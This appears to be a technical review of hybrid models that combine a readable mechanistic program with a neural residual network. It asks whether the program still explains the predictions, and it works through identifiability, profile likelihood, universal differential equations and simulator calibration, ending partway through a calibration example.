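# Hybrid models of an explicit program and a neural residual: does the program still explain the predictions?

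## What are these hybrid models, and what would it mean for the program to explain them?

A hybrid model makes predictions by combining an explicit program, which a person can read, with a neural network that learns from data what the program misses. The program (written f, with parameters θ) can be a set of equations, a simulator or a piece of code. The neural network, called the residual network (written g, with weights φ), can fit almost any function, but its individual weights have no meaning on their own. The whole hybrid is written h. Engineers and scientists use hybrids to forecast weather, control robots, run chemical reactors and model disease. Some call them grey-box models, semi-parametric models or residual physics, and many authors call the program the mechanistic, physical or scientific model.

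Hybrid models combine a program with a neural network because each is strong where the other is weak. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, describe models built from first principles as needing little data and staying reliable in new conditions as long as their assumptions hold, though they often leave out some of what happens. Networks can capture complicated relationships in large data sets, but without explaining the underlying mechanism. According to Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, engineers value the program because it keeps the network's predictions sensible when data are scarce. Scientists want better accuracy while giving up as little as possible of the program's power to explain, so they have more to lose if the program contributes little to the predictions.

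### A pendulum with the friction left out

A case small enough to follow in full comes from Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. They simulated a pendulum that gradually slows down. With q for its angle and v for its angular velocity, the motion obeys

dq/dt = v,  dv/dt = −ω₀² sin q − αv

where ω₀ sets the pace of the swing and α the strength of the friction. The program they supplied lacks the last term. It has dv/dt = −ω₀² sin q, and ω₀ is its only parameter. To turn such equations into a forecast, a computer starts from a known angle and velocity, works out the rates of change, takes a short step forward in time and repeats. Fitting the program means adjusting ω₀ until the simulated swing lies as close as possible to the observed one.

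No value of ω₀ can make the program fit well. The program keeps the energy of the swing, E = ½v² + ω₀²(1 − cos q), constant, so the simulated pendulum always rises to the same height. In the damped pendulum, E falls at the rate αv². Fitting can only make the mismatch a little smaller by distorting ω₀. Yin and colleagues found that the fitted parameter missed its true value by 13.2 percent. The forecasts were also poor. Over 40 time steps, the logarithm of the mean squared error (lower is better) was −0.14, compared with −2.84 for a neural network with no physics in it.

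They then added a network to the rates of change. Ideally, this network learns the function −αv and nothing else. The forecast error fell to −7.86, close to the −8.28 of a program that includes the friction term, and the parameter error fell to 4.0 percent. These improvements came under a training rule that keeps the network's contribution as small as the fit allows. Yin and colleagues point out that the fit alone does not determine how to divide the dynamics between the program and the network, and that the network could capture all of them.

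### Where the idea comes from

Hybrid models originated in chemical engineering in the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow while the operator feeds in nutrients. They expressed what they knew of the process as a partial first-principles model and used a neural network to estimate the parameters they could neither measure nor easily derive. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling Chemical Processes Using Prior Knowledge and Neural Networks*, likewise used a simple process model to support networks trained only on sparse, noisy plant data.

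According to Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, process engineers adopted the term "hybrid modelling" and control engineers adopted "grey-box modelling", which covers a somewhat wider range of models. Yin and colleagues write that early work raised the difficulty of getting a hybrid model's two parts to work together properly but did not resolve it.

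Interest in these hybrid models revived with deep learning. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) named one popular family and published software that trains neural networks inside differential-equation solvers. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) observe that AI tools that write code have more recently let biologists with little training in modelling build hybrids.

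### Five ways to join the parts

How much one can say about the program's role depends first on where the network sits.

| How the parts join | Formula | What the program supplies by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Residual added to the output | h(x) = f(x; θ) + g(x; φ) | A complete prediction |
| Residual added inside the dynamics | dx/dt = f(x; θ) + g(x; φ) | A share of each rate of change, but no fixed share of the forecast |
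| Network in place of a term | dx/dt = f(x, g(x; φ); θ) | The other terms, with a gap where the network was |
| Network sets the parameters over time | dx/dt = f(x; θ(t)), θ(t) = g(x(t); φ) | The form of the equation, without the values |
| Network transforms the program's output | h(x) = g(x, f(x; θ); φ) | An input to the network |

Adding the residual to the program's output gives the cleanest separation between program and network. Deleting the network still leaves a forecast, and the difference between that forecast and the hybrid's is exactly what the network supplied. Kuang and Lin choose this form because they want the program to be of some use without the network. Schweidtmann and colleagues make this part of their definition, calling a hybrid's structure parallel only if the program can describe the system independently and the network merely improves on it. The drawback is that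 nobody can expect the correction to hold far from the training data. The program's contribution can also be known precisely and still explain very little, as when f(x) is 100, g(x) is −97 and the prediction is 3.

The pendulum belongs to the form in which the residual enters the dynamics. So does the method of Blakseth, Rasheed and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network enabled corrective source term approach to hybrid analysis*, which they tested on the flow of heat along one dimension. At each step their method solves the uncorrected heat equation, passes the solution to a network, adds the network's output to the equation as if it were an extra source of heat, and solves again. In a form like this the two parts separate at any single instant. Over time they do not, as the forecast at time T makes plain:

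x(T) = x(0) + ∫ f(x(t)) dt + ∫ g(x(t)) dt

The first integral depends on the network as well as the program, because it runs along a path that the network has helped to shape. After a few damped swings, the frictionless equation is being evaluated at combinations of angle and speed that the frictionless pendulum would not have reached. Switching the network off therefore produces a different path, and the gap between the two paths does not equal the second integral. Kuang and Lin grant that this form is more expressive, but say it can be seen as compromising the program's physical character.

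A universal differential equation (UDE) is a differential equation in which a network stands in for one or more unknown terms. In the example that Rackauckas and colleagues give, a scientist studies prey x and predators y, knows the birth rate b of the prey, and assumes that the predators die off at some constant rate m. How the species affect each other is unknown, so networks fill those places:

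dx/dt = bx + g₁(x, y),  dy/dt = −my + g₂(x, y)

Without the networks, the prey multiply without limit and the predators die out, so the remaining equations give a forecast of little use. The network also doesn't have to be a separate term added to the equations. De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, modeled a motor-driven crank that pushes a slider against a spring, and used a network to represent the unknown load force in the equations of motion. They trained the network together with the physical parameters on 20 recorded movements, using only the motor's torque, angle and speed. They then extracted the network and interpreted its output as spring force and friction. They could check the spring force because they had measured the spring separately. Because the network's output enters the equations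 as a force, it has a physical meaning, at least in principle.

Rackauckas and colleagues use "UDE" for any differential equation that a flexible function approximator defines "in full or part", so the label also covers equations with no program in them. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) writes the whole range as one formula with switches. The model is a hybrid when the program's switch is 1 and a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network alone supplies the rates of change, when it is 0.

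When the network sets the program's parameters, as in the bioreactor of Psichogios and Ungar, every prediction has to pass through the program's equation, yet the program can predict nothing until the network has supplied the values. What the program does fix is a shape. Schweidtmann and colleagues illustrate this with a response y to three inputs, where the modeller knows that the effect of the third one levels off:

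y = g(x₁, x₂) · x₃/(x₃ + p)

The network sets the upper limit of the curve, and the program sets its shape. For a system with only main effects and interactions, this requires four experiments instead of eight by their count, and the model can extrapolate in x₃ beyond the tested values. This depends on keeping x₃ out of the network's inputs, because otherwise the network could multiply by (x₃ + p)/x₃ and cancel the program's curve.

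The last form, h(x) = g(x, f(x)), gives the fewest assurances. The network receives both the raw input and the program's output, and Kuang and Lin write that it "has the final say on predictions". It can fit the data even if its output does not vary with f(x) at all, and Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, warns that training may then leave the program unused. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, had met the same difficulty in networks that compress data into a few numbers, some of them meant to be physical quantities, and generate new data from them. They called keeping the physics in meaningful use a key technical challenge. Many practical designs nest several of these forms. Takeishi (2026) gives the example g₃(x, f₁(x, g₂(x))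 · g₁(f₂(x))), a formula that does not show how much f₁ or f₂ contributes to the prediction.

### When is a program a faithful explanation?

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that actually produced the prediction. This usage comes from research on language-processing systems, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case.

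A program that runs on its own is faithful by construction, because the steps a person reads are the steps the computer executes. When an explanation is itself a model that can make predictions, researchers often measure its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match those of the model it explains. For the frictionless pendulum, the explanation and the model are the same program, so fidelity is complete. The program can still forecast badly, and it will whenever the world contains something, such as friction, for which it has no term.

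Adding a network g corrects the program's forecast, but working through the program f by hand is then no longer guaranteed to give the hybrid's prediction. A full description of f and g together would still be faithful, but the description of g would consist of weights that no one can interpret. Saying that the program explains the prediction is therefore a factual claim about how much of the computation runs through f, and it can be wrong.

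Much of the literature holds that a hybrid inherits the interpretability of mechanistic models. *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) states this directly, and Blakseth and colleagues say much the same of their corrected heat equation. Jacovi and Goldberg would want it tested, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. They recall that researchers credited the attention mechanism, a component of neural networks, with this property until later studies cast doubt on it.

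*MetaPhysiCa* (2023) used a deliberately weak epidemic program as the starting point for a hybrid. In this program the disease is not infectious, so the number of susceptible people never changes, and infected people recover at a constant rate γ. Once a network is added, the hybrid may forecast an outbreak. Every new infection in that forecast comes from the network, because the program can only lower the number of infected people. The program's readable equations therefore don't explain the outbreak.

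Few cases are that clear-cut, and faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this in general, and suggest that an explanation may be faithful enough for some tasks or regions of the input but not others. The pendulum is an example, even when training has gone perfectly and the network has learned only −αv. The program accounts for all of the acceleration at the top of each swing, where the velocity is zero, and the network accounts for all of it at the lowest point, where sin q is zero, so a single figure for the whole model would hide this variation.

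### When is a program true of the system?

A program is true of the system if its terms and parameter values match the process that generated the data. The frictionless pendulum model, run alone, is faithful because it describes exactly how the computer arrives at the forecast, but it is not true because real pendulums have friction. Calling a program "physical" does not make it true either, since, as Kuang and Lin remark, the two words are not synonyms.

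A program can also be true of the pendulum but describe nothing about how the hybrid computes its output. This happens when the program f is the complete damped equation, with the correct ω₀ and α, and the hybrid passes its output to a network g(x, f(x)) that, after training, does not vary with f(x).

Whether an explanation needs to be faithful or true depends on its use. An auditor who wants to know why a model issued a certain forecast needs a faithful explanation. A biologist who wants to know what a drug will do needs a true one, at least for the part of the program that the drug affects. Van Aalst and colleagues give the example of an inhibitor, which changes one rate constant in a cell. A hybrid can predict the inhibitor's effect only if the program has that rate right and the network has not taken over its role. The usual held-out data cannot show whether this is so, because they test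 forecasts under conditions like those already observed, and the biologist is asking about an intervention.

### What can the data determine?

To infer from a good fit that the program is true, one needs to know whether the data could have singled that program out. A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Van Aalst and colleagues give the two standard ways this can fail. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if even perfect measurements of whatever the experimenter observes would not determine its value. For instance, if a and b enter a model only as the product ab, no experiment on that model will separate them. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the available data do not determine it, although better data might. For example, if a reaction's rate is Vc/(K + c), where c is a concentration, then the rate is almost exactly (V/K)c as long as c stays far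 below K. Noisy measurements in that range reveal little beyond the ratio V/K, but predictions within the range can still be excellent.

A hybrid model has an unknown function as well as unknown parameters. Different network weights can produce the same function, so it makes sense to ask whether the data determine the function (functional identifiability) rather than the weights. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) examines a substance X that promotes its own production and decays at a rate d. Replacing the known production function with a network g gives dx/dt = g(x) − dx. The fitted curves look the same as before, but the data now determine only the right-hand side as a whole, not g and d separately.

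The outcome can also depend on what the experimenter measures. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) considers two substances that activate each other:

dx₁/dt = f(x₂) − cx₁,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − dx₂

Here f is the unknown function, and c and d are unknown decay rates. If only x₂ is measured, eliminating x₁ leaves one equation in which the unknowns appear only as c + d and f(x₂) − cdx₂. Any f, c and d that leave both expressions unchanged fit the data equally well. Measuring x₁ instead removes the ambiguity.

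Identifiability bears more directly on truth than on faithfulness. A trained hybrid has fixed values of θ and φ and computes its output in one definite way, so one can examine what the program does inside it even if other values would have fitted equally well. But if the data do not determine θ, the fit gives no reason to believe that its values describe the system. Even an identifiable parameter can be wrong when the program lacks a term. The frictionless pendulum model had a single parameter and no network that could compensate for changes in it, yet the fitted value was 13.2 percent off.

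## Why can the network take over without the fit getting worse?

Suppose that y depends on x through y = 2x + 0.5x³, and that a modeller has perfect measurements of both. The program is a straight line, f(x) = θx, with the slope θ as its only parameter. The residual network g can represent any function of x, and the hybrid adds the two parts: h(x) = θx + g(x). With θ = 2, the hybrid fits perfectly once the network has learned 0.5x³. With θ = 0, it fits perfectly once the network has learned the whole curve. Even θ = 10 works, because the network can learn to subtract the excess. Every slope has a matching network:

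g(x) = (2 − θ)x + 0.5x³

| θ | What the network learns | Program's output at x = 2 | Network's output at x = 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5x³ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 2x + 0.5x³ | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | −8x + 0.5x³ | 20 | −12 | 8 |

All three rows describe the same function h, so they agree at every x, including values far outside the training data. Neither a held-out test set nor more data of the same kind can distinguish them. They differ only in what the program and the network each compute. At θ = 0 the program contributes nothing, and at θ = 10 the network mostly cancels the program's output. The fit also can't determine which slope to call the right one.

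### A flat profile loss

A loss L(θ, φ) measures how badly the hybrid fits the data with program parameters θ and network weights φ. Takeishi describes the problem through the profile loss, which is the lowest loss that any choice of weights can reach at a given θ:

J(θ) = min over φ of L(θ, φ)

One computes J(θ) by fixing θ, training the network as well as possible, recording the loss and repeating this for other values of θ. For the straight line without a network, the mean squared error is a parabola in θ with a single minimum, so exactly one slope fits the data best. Adding the unrestricted network lowers the error to zero for every θ. Takeishi states the general condition as J(θ) ≈ ε for all θ, where ε is some small loss. When this condition holds, minimising the loss no longer identifies θ.

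This can happen even when the program's parameters would be easy to estimate from the program's own output. In the example, one direct measurement of θx at x = 1 would give the slope. Takeishi assumes that the parameters would be easy to estimate in this way, that the network can approximate any function, and that the data contain x and y but not the program's output.

In an additive hybrid, changing the parameters from θ to θ* changes the program's output by f(x; θ*) − f(x; θ). The profile loss is flat where the network can subtract that difference, because the fit then stays the same. An unrestricted network could subtract it for any θ*, but a real network has a limited number of weights, so its profile loss eventually rises at values of θ too extreme for the network to offset. In the form h(x) = g(x, f(x; θ)), the network doesn't have to offset the change, because it can ignore the program's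 output.

Even when the profile loss is flat, the program may still contribute to the predictions of a particular trained model. In the example, training might well end near θ = 2. But the loss is equally low for every slope, so the starting values and the optimiser determine where training ends. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the program supplies much of the prediction.

### A decay rate that production can offset

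The same trade occurs inside differential equations. It explains why the data could not separate production from decay in the self-activation loop, the self-promoting substance X that Loman and Baker study in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*:

dX/dt = A(X) − dX

Here A(X) is the production rate, which the network has to learn, and d is the decay rate. For any other decay rate d*, define a new production function:

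A*(X) = A(X) + (d* − d)X

Putting both into the equation gives

A*(X) − d*X = A(X) + d*X − dX − d*X = A(X) − dX

The rate of change at each X stays the same, so the trajectory from each starting point does too. In the simulation, the true decay rate is 0.5 and the true production function is a Hill function, vXⁿ/(Xⁿ + Kⁿ), an S-shaped formula that biologists often use for production that levels off. At X = 0.3, production is 0.3 and decay is 0.15, so X rises at 0.15. With d* = 1.5, production would be 0.6 and decay 0.45, so X would still rise at 0.15.

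Knowing something about the shape of A can shrink this set of solutions. For example, production may be known to saturate, meaning that it levels off when X is large. The slope of A* exceeds the slope of A by d* − d everywhere, so if A levels off, A* levels off only when d* = d, which makes the solution unique. The weaker requirement that production never falls as X rises rules out every d* below d but none above it. Similarly, the slope of g in the running example is 2 − θ + 1.5x², so requiring the network's output to rise with x rules out every θ above 2 but no smaller value.

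Production also cannot be negative, which requires d* ≥ d − A(X)/X at every positive X. If production levels off, A(X)/X shrinks towards zero as X grows, so over all possible values the condition again becomes d* ≥ d. Loman and Baker point out that real data restrict the network mainly within the observed range of X, where the condition can be much weaker. In their own simulation it excludes no positive decay rate, because X starts at 0.18 and only rises, so production exceeds decay throughout and A(X)/X is larger than d.

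Saturation has the same weakness. A network can follow A* over the observed range and level off beyond it, where there are no data to check it against. Saturation therefore ensures uniqueness only for ideal data that cover every value of X.

### When other equations settle the matter

*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* proves a general result that includes the self-activation loop. Whenever the equation for a single variable is the sum of an unknown function of that variable and a known formula with a free parameter, the function can offset any change in the parameter. The paper extends this to systems in which every equation has its own unknown function of all the variables. If the modeller measures every variable, the data determine only each right-hand side as a whole. A neural ordinary differential equation, which contains no program,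 would learn the same right-hand sides. The paper concludes that in such cases the hybrid formulation "contributes no mechanistic knowledge at all".

In larger systems one can often see which parameters are at risk by comparing each term with the network's inputs. Consider an oscillator with position x and velocity v:

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = g(x) − kx − cv

Because the network receives only the position x, it can offset any change in the stiffness k, since kx is a function of position, but not a change in the damping c. A network that also received the velocity could offset both. Offsetting can also fail if the parameter or the unknown function appears in a second equation, because a change that balances one equation may unbalance the other.

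A second species removes the ambiguity of the self-activation loop in this way. Take again two substances that activate each other, with A as the unknown function, but let both decay at the same rate d:

dX/dt = A(Y) − dX,  dY/dt = X − dY

The second equation gives X = Y′ + dY, where a prime marks a rate of change. Putting this into the first equation leaves a single equation for Y:

Y″ = A(Y) − d²Y − 2dY′

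Changing d alters the terms d²Y and 2dY′. The network can offset the change in d²Y, which depends only on Y, but not the change in 2dY′, because the rate of change of Y is not one of its inputs. Perfect measurements of Y therefore determine d, and then A. This is the standard algebraic test for structural identifiability, which involves eliminating the unmeasured variables and checking which combinations of the unknowns remain.

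When the decay rates c and d differ, measuring only Y is not enough to determine them, but knowing the initial amount of X as well can be. The second equation at time zero then gives d = (X(0) − Y′(0))/Y(0), and c and A follow.

Knowledge about the unknown function can have the same effect. In the predator–prey equation dx/dt = bx + g₁(x, y), an unconstrained network can absorb any change in the prey's birth rate b. But g₁ stands for the effect of predators on prey, so it should be zero when there are no predators. Changing b to b* would require adding (b − b*)x to the network, and that term is not zero when y = 0. A modeller who builds this requirement into g₁ and the matching one into g₂, and who measures both species, can recover both rates and both functions. Without predators, for example, the prey's growth gives b directly. In practice, the data therefore need to include periods when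 one of the species is rare.

### A network that receives only the program's output

A network that transforms the program's output is less free if it does not also receive the raw input. In the running example, let h(x) = g(θx), where g is the network. Any slope θ except zero still allows a perfect fit, with g(z) = 2z/θ + 0.5(z/θ)³. A slope of zero fails because the network receives the same input at every x and can only return a constant. The data still do not determine θ, but the hybrid needs the program to make its predictions, so an undetermined parameter does not imply an unused program.

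Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) study this arrangement, with the network modelling the measurement, in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*. For example, an epidemiologist may know the equations of an epidemic but observe it only through virus in wastewater, without knowing how the signal relates to the number of infected people. A network then turns the program's state into the measured signal. Loman and colleagues assume that the signal always rises, or always falls, as the quantity behind it increases.

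Their simplest program is dX/dt = p − dX, with constant production p and decay rate d, and its behaviour depends on p:

- If p is zero, neither d nor the network's function is identifiable. X decays exponentially, and raising an exponential to a power gives another exponential with a different rate, so the network can imitate any decay rate.
- If p is known and positive, both are identifiable.
- If p is positive but unknown, d is identifiable, while p and the network's function are known only up to a common scale.

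The proposed explanation is that the unknown function stretches the X axis but not the time axis. Close to a steady state, any smooth function is almost a straight line, so the signal settles at the same rate as X. The signal therefore preserves properties that show up in the timing.

In the standard SIR epidemic model, which tracks susceptible, infected and recovered people, Loman and colleagues find that perfect wastewater data determine the recovery rate. The data determine the infection rate and the network's function only up to a scale factor, which can be fixed if the population size is known. In a predator-prey model where the predators are observed only through a proxy such as droppings, the data determine the prey's growth rate and the predators' death rate but not the strength of predation, even if the modeller counts the prey directly.

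### Two divisions and two tests

These results concern perfect data. Identifiability can fail for a parameter or for a function, and in each case the cause can be structural or practical. The two divisions are independent of each other, and each combination needs its own method:

| | Structural: would perfect data suffice? | Practical: do these data suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the program | Algebra on the equations | Profile likelihood |
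| Function learned by the network | Algebra on the equations | Ensemble of independent fits |

Profile likelihood works like the profile loss but uses the logarithm of the likelihood, so the best fit is a maximum instead of a minimum. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model. For each value of one parameter, the modeller re-optimises all the other parameters and the network's weights, then records the best log-likelihood. The values whose log-likelihood lies within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, where 1.92 is half of 3.84, the usual 95 percent threshold for one parameter in a likelihood-ratio test. A completely flat curve indicates structural non-identifiability, a broad plateau indicates practical non-identifiability, and a sharp peak indicates that the data determine the parameter. The method takes a lot of computation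 for hybrids, because every point on the curve requires training the network again.

A function has no single value to fix, so Loman and Baker use ensembles instead. They train the hybrid many times from different random starting points, typically keep 100 to 200 good fits, and compare the functions the networks learned. A fit counts as good if it matches the data at least as well as the true parameters do. With real data the true parameters are unknown, but a cut-off 1.92 below the best log-likelihood gave similar results. They measure an ensemble's spread by the average L² distance (the square root of the integrated squared difference) between its functions.

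If good fits contain very different functions, the data do not determine the function. If all the functions agree, the data may still not determine it, because the network may be unable to represent, or the optimiser to find, other functions that fit equally well. In the running example, a network that could only produce multiples of x³ would return 0.5x³ every time, and the ensemble would agree perfectly because of the network's design.

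Loman and Baker give an example of this in their supplementary experiments, where they simulated the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a gene whose product eventually suppresses its own production. A network whose output could only fall as the product increased gave an ensemble whose members agreed closely, and so did a Hill function with unknown parameters. But both ensembles gave wrong values at low amounts of the product.

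### What does replacing a formula with a network cost?

Loman and Baker ran their main experiments on data simulated from known equations, with added noise. They could therefore compare every estimate with the truth, but the results do not show how often each outcome occurs with real measurements. Their networks had at most 12 hidden units, and they added no penalty on the network's size or output. Most experiments compared three versions of a model. In the first, the function was completely known. In the second, its formula was known but the parameters had to be estimated. In the third, the UDE, a network replaced the formula. The gap between the second and third versions shows how much worse the results are when the formula is unknown.

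For the self-activation loop, all three versions fitted the data equally well. The likelihood profile for the decay rate had a sharp peak in the first two, while in the UDE the likelihood barely changed over a broad range of values. It did fall at high decay rates, but Loman and Baker attribute this to the small network, which probably could not represent the steep functions needed there, rather than to information in the data.

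In the two-species loop, the result depended on which species were measured. With 20 noisy measurements of X alone, the UDE fitted X well but predicted Y badly. The version with the Hill formula did the same, so the network was not the only problem. With measurements of both species, both versions recovered the decay rate and the function, even with three times as much noise.

| Model and data | Spread with the Hill formula | Spread with a network |
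|---|---|---|
| Self-activation loop | 0.025 | 3.98 |
| Two species, X measured, 10% noise | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| Two species, both measured, 10% noise | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| Two species, both measured, 30% noise | 0.0006 | 0.161 |

Loman and Baker describe the extra loss from using a network in the two-species loop as small. It is small in the plots of the functions, but with both species measured, the network's spread is still more than 200 times that of the formula. The failure with X alone was practical, since 80 measurements of X with 1 percent noise were enough to recover everything. They also found conditions under which the formula had a clear advantage. In one simulation, where Y stayed below the steepest part of the Hill curve, knowing the formula was enough to determine the function and the decay rate, while the UDE left some doubt about both.

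The insect model shows a much larger loss. It follows eggs E, larvae L and mature insects M:

dE/dt = rM − (k₁ + d₁)E
dL/dt = k₁E − (k₂ + m(L))L
dM/dt = k₂L − d₂M

Here r is the rate of egg laying and m(L) is the death rate of larvae, which rises when they compete for food. In the larval equation, k₂ and m(L) appear only as a sum, so a network that replaces m could absorb a change in k₂. The third equation makes this harder, because k₂ also sets how fast larvae mature. The model is still structurally non-identifiable if all its rates are unknown, so Loman and Baker supplied every rate except r and the function m. They then measured larvae and mature insects and tested how well each version predicted the eggs.

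The data ranged from 30 measurements with 7 percent noise to 100 measurements with 1 percent noise, with 40 data sets at each of ten levels. The estimate of r, the recovered death rate and the prediction of the eggs were all drastically worse with the formula than with the known function, and drastically worse again with the network. One likely trade-off in the equations is that more eggs combined with a higher death rate can leave almost the same number of larvae. With better data, the UDE's predictions and learned function improved faster than its estimate of r, so an accurate prediction of the unmeasured eggs would not have shown that r was well determined.

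### Two unknown functions at once

One might expect a second network to make matters much worse. Loman and Baker tested this on the incoherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in gene regulation in which X suppresses the production of Y but promotes the conversion of Y into Z:

dX/dt = 1 − dX
dY/dt = R(X) − A(X)Y − dY
dZ/dt = A(X)Y − dZ

They replaced R, A or both with networks and measured all three species 20 times with 25 percent noise. The decay rate d stayed well determined in every version. The equations suggest why. The first contains no network, so measurements of X determine d regardless of the other two. The term A(X)Y also appears in the equations for Y and Z, so a network that distorted it to improve the fit to Y would worsen the fit to Z.

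The fits recovered the functions less well than the decay rate. Loman and Baker report that the fits recovered the true functions in all cases, and that replacing one function with a network had relatively little effect on the other. The spreads in their supplement only partly support this. With both formulas known, the spread of R was 0.0017. It rose to 1.07 when a network replaced A, even though R still had its correct formula. The spread of A rose from 0.0009 to 1.06 when a network replaced R. Using two networks gave spreads of 1.07 and 1.26, so on these figures most of the increase came with the first network.

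The number of experiments also mattered. When only Z was measured in a single experiment, the UDE predicted Y wrongly and X poorly. With measurements of Z from experiments that started under different conditions, it predicted all three species correctly.

### Restricting the shape of the network's function

A modeller who does not know a function's formula may still know that it always falls, or that it stays between two limits. Loman and Baker built such knowledge into the network. A network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them through fixed curves. If all the curves rise and all the weights are positive, the output can only rise with the input. If the weights are all negative and the number of layers is odd, the output can only fall. To impose limits, Loman and Baker squeezed the last layer's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then rescaled it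 to the permitted range.

They tested these restrictions on a chain of four species in which each suppresses the production of the next, and they measured only the last one. The same unknown function R governs every link:

dX₁/dt = −dX₁
dX₂/dt = R(X₁) − dX₂
dX₃/dt = R(X₂) − dX₃
dX₄/dt = R(X₃) − dX₄

With no restrictions on their shape, the network's functions had an average spread of 3.66 × 10¹³, so at least some of them must have taken enormous values without harming the fit to X₄. Allowing only falling functions reduced the spread to 7.41, and adding the limits reduced it to 0.74. The restricted network did better than the correct Hill formula with unknown parameters, which had a spread of 10.4. It also estimated the decay rate almost as precisely as if the function had been known exactly, and it predicted the three unmeasured species accurately.

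This comparison favours the network, because Loman and Baker gave it the exact limits of the true function. They acknowledge that such tight limits may not be available in practice, and that one could impose them on the Hill formula too. In the Goodwin oscillator, the same two restrictions again made the function identifiable, but they left the confidence interval for the program's parameter about as wide as it was without them, and much wider than when the function was known.

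### A rigid program can be precise and wrong

The cases so far make a fixed formula look safer than a network, because the formula leaves less room for trades. That holds only if the formula is right. Loman and Baker simulated an SIR epidemic in which the risk of infection did not grow in proportion to the number of infected people:

dS/dt = −B(S, I)S,  dI/dt = B(S, I)S − γI,  dR/dt = γI

The standard model sets B = βI, but in the simulation B grew roughly with the square root of I. The data were 50 measurements of the infected only, with 20 percent noise. The recovery rate γ was estimated from them with four models: one with B known, one with the right formula for B but unknown parameters, one with a neural network for B, and the standard model.

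All four reproduced the infection data closely, so the fit did not reveal that the standard model was wrong. That model predicted a larger outbreak than the true one. Its profile for γ was narrow, which would normally suggest a reliable estimate, but it peaked at the wrong value. The UDE's profile was consistent with the true value and hardly wider than the right formula's. The standard model's bias was modest in this example. In a similar test on the feedforward loop, a wrong formula caused larger errors, but it also fit poorly, which made the mistake easier to notice.

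The network could not take over the role of γ here because the surrounding equations limit γ whatever the infection function is. New infections cannot be negative, so the number of infected people can never fall faster than γI. The steepest proportional decline in the data therefore sets a lower limit on γ. Total recoveries, which equal γ times the sum of I over time, cannot exceed the population, so a known population sets an upper limit. Both limits depend on the rest of the program being correct. If the recovery rate changed during the epidemic, the estimate of γ could be wrong even with a flexible infection term.

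## What do the program's parameters mean when the program is incomplete?

Researchers could compare the pendulum's fitted ω₀ with its true value only because they had simulated the data. With a real system, nobody has the true value. If the program leaves something out, no θ makes it match the system, so someone has to decide which θ counts as correct.

In the running example, suppose x is how far someone stretches a spring and y = 2x + 0.5x³ is the force pulling back. The program θx is the textbook law for springs, with θ as the stiffness. This spring gets stiffer as it stretches, so it has no single stiffness. Its stiffness is 2 for very small stretches, but an engineer who wants one number for stretches of up to 2 units would do better with a larger one. Statisticians faced the same choice when they fitted computer simulators to measurements.

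### A simulator plus a discrepancy

Calibration uses measurements of a real system to estimate simulator inputs that cannot be measured directly. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, give the example of spot welding, in which an electric current melts two metal sheets together. The experimenter sets the current and the pressure and measures the size of the weld. The simulator also requires as input the electrical resistance where the sheets touch, which the experimenter cannot measure.

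The usual approach was to assume that the simulator would match reality once its parameters were right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, dropped that assumption and added a term for what the simulator gets wrong:

z(x) = f(x; θ) + δ(x) + e

Here z is an observation, f the simulator, δ an unknown function called the discrepancy, and e the measurement noise. (Their version also multiplies f by an unknown constant, which one can treat as another parameter.) This is the additive hybrid, with δ in place of the residual network.

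Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses the distribution's average, usually zero, and how strongly the function's values at nearby inputs are correlated. These choices form a prior distribution, which expresses what the modeller believes before seeing the data. Combining this prior with the data gives a posterior distribution for θ and δ together.

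### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this approach on an invented machine that turns effort x into work. The program is a straight line, βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work without losses. The true rate is 0.65, but friction and other losses grow with effort, so the actual output is

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

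In a lecture on the same example, O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, first fitted the line with no discrepancy term. These are the estimates of β, with their uncertainty in brackets:

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
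| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

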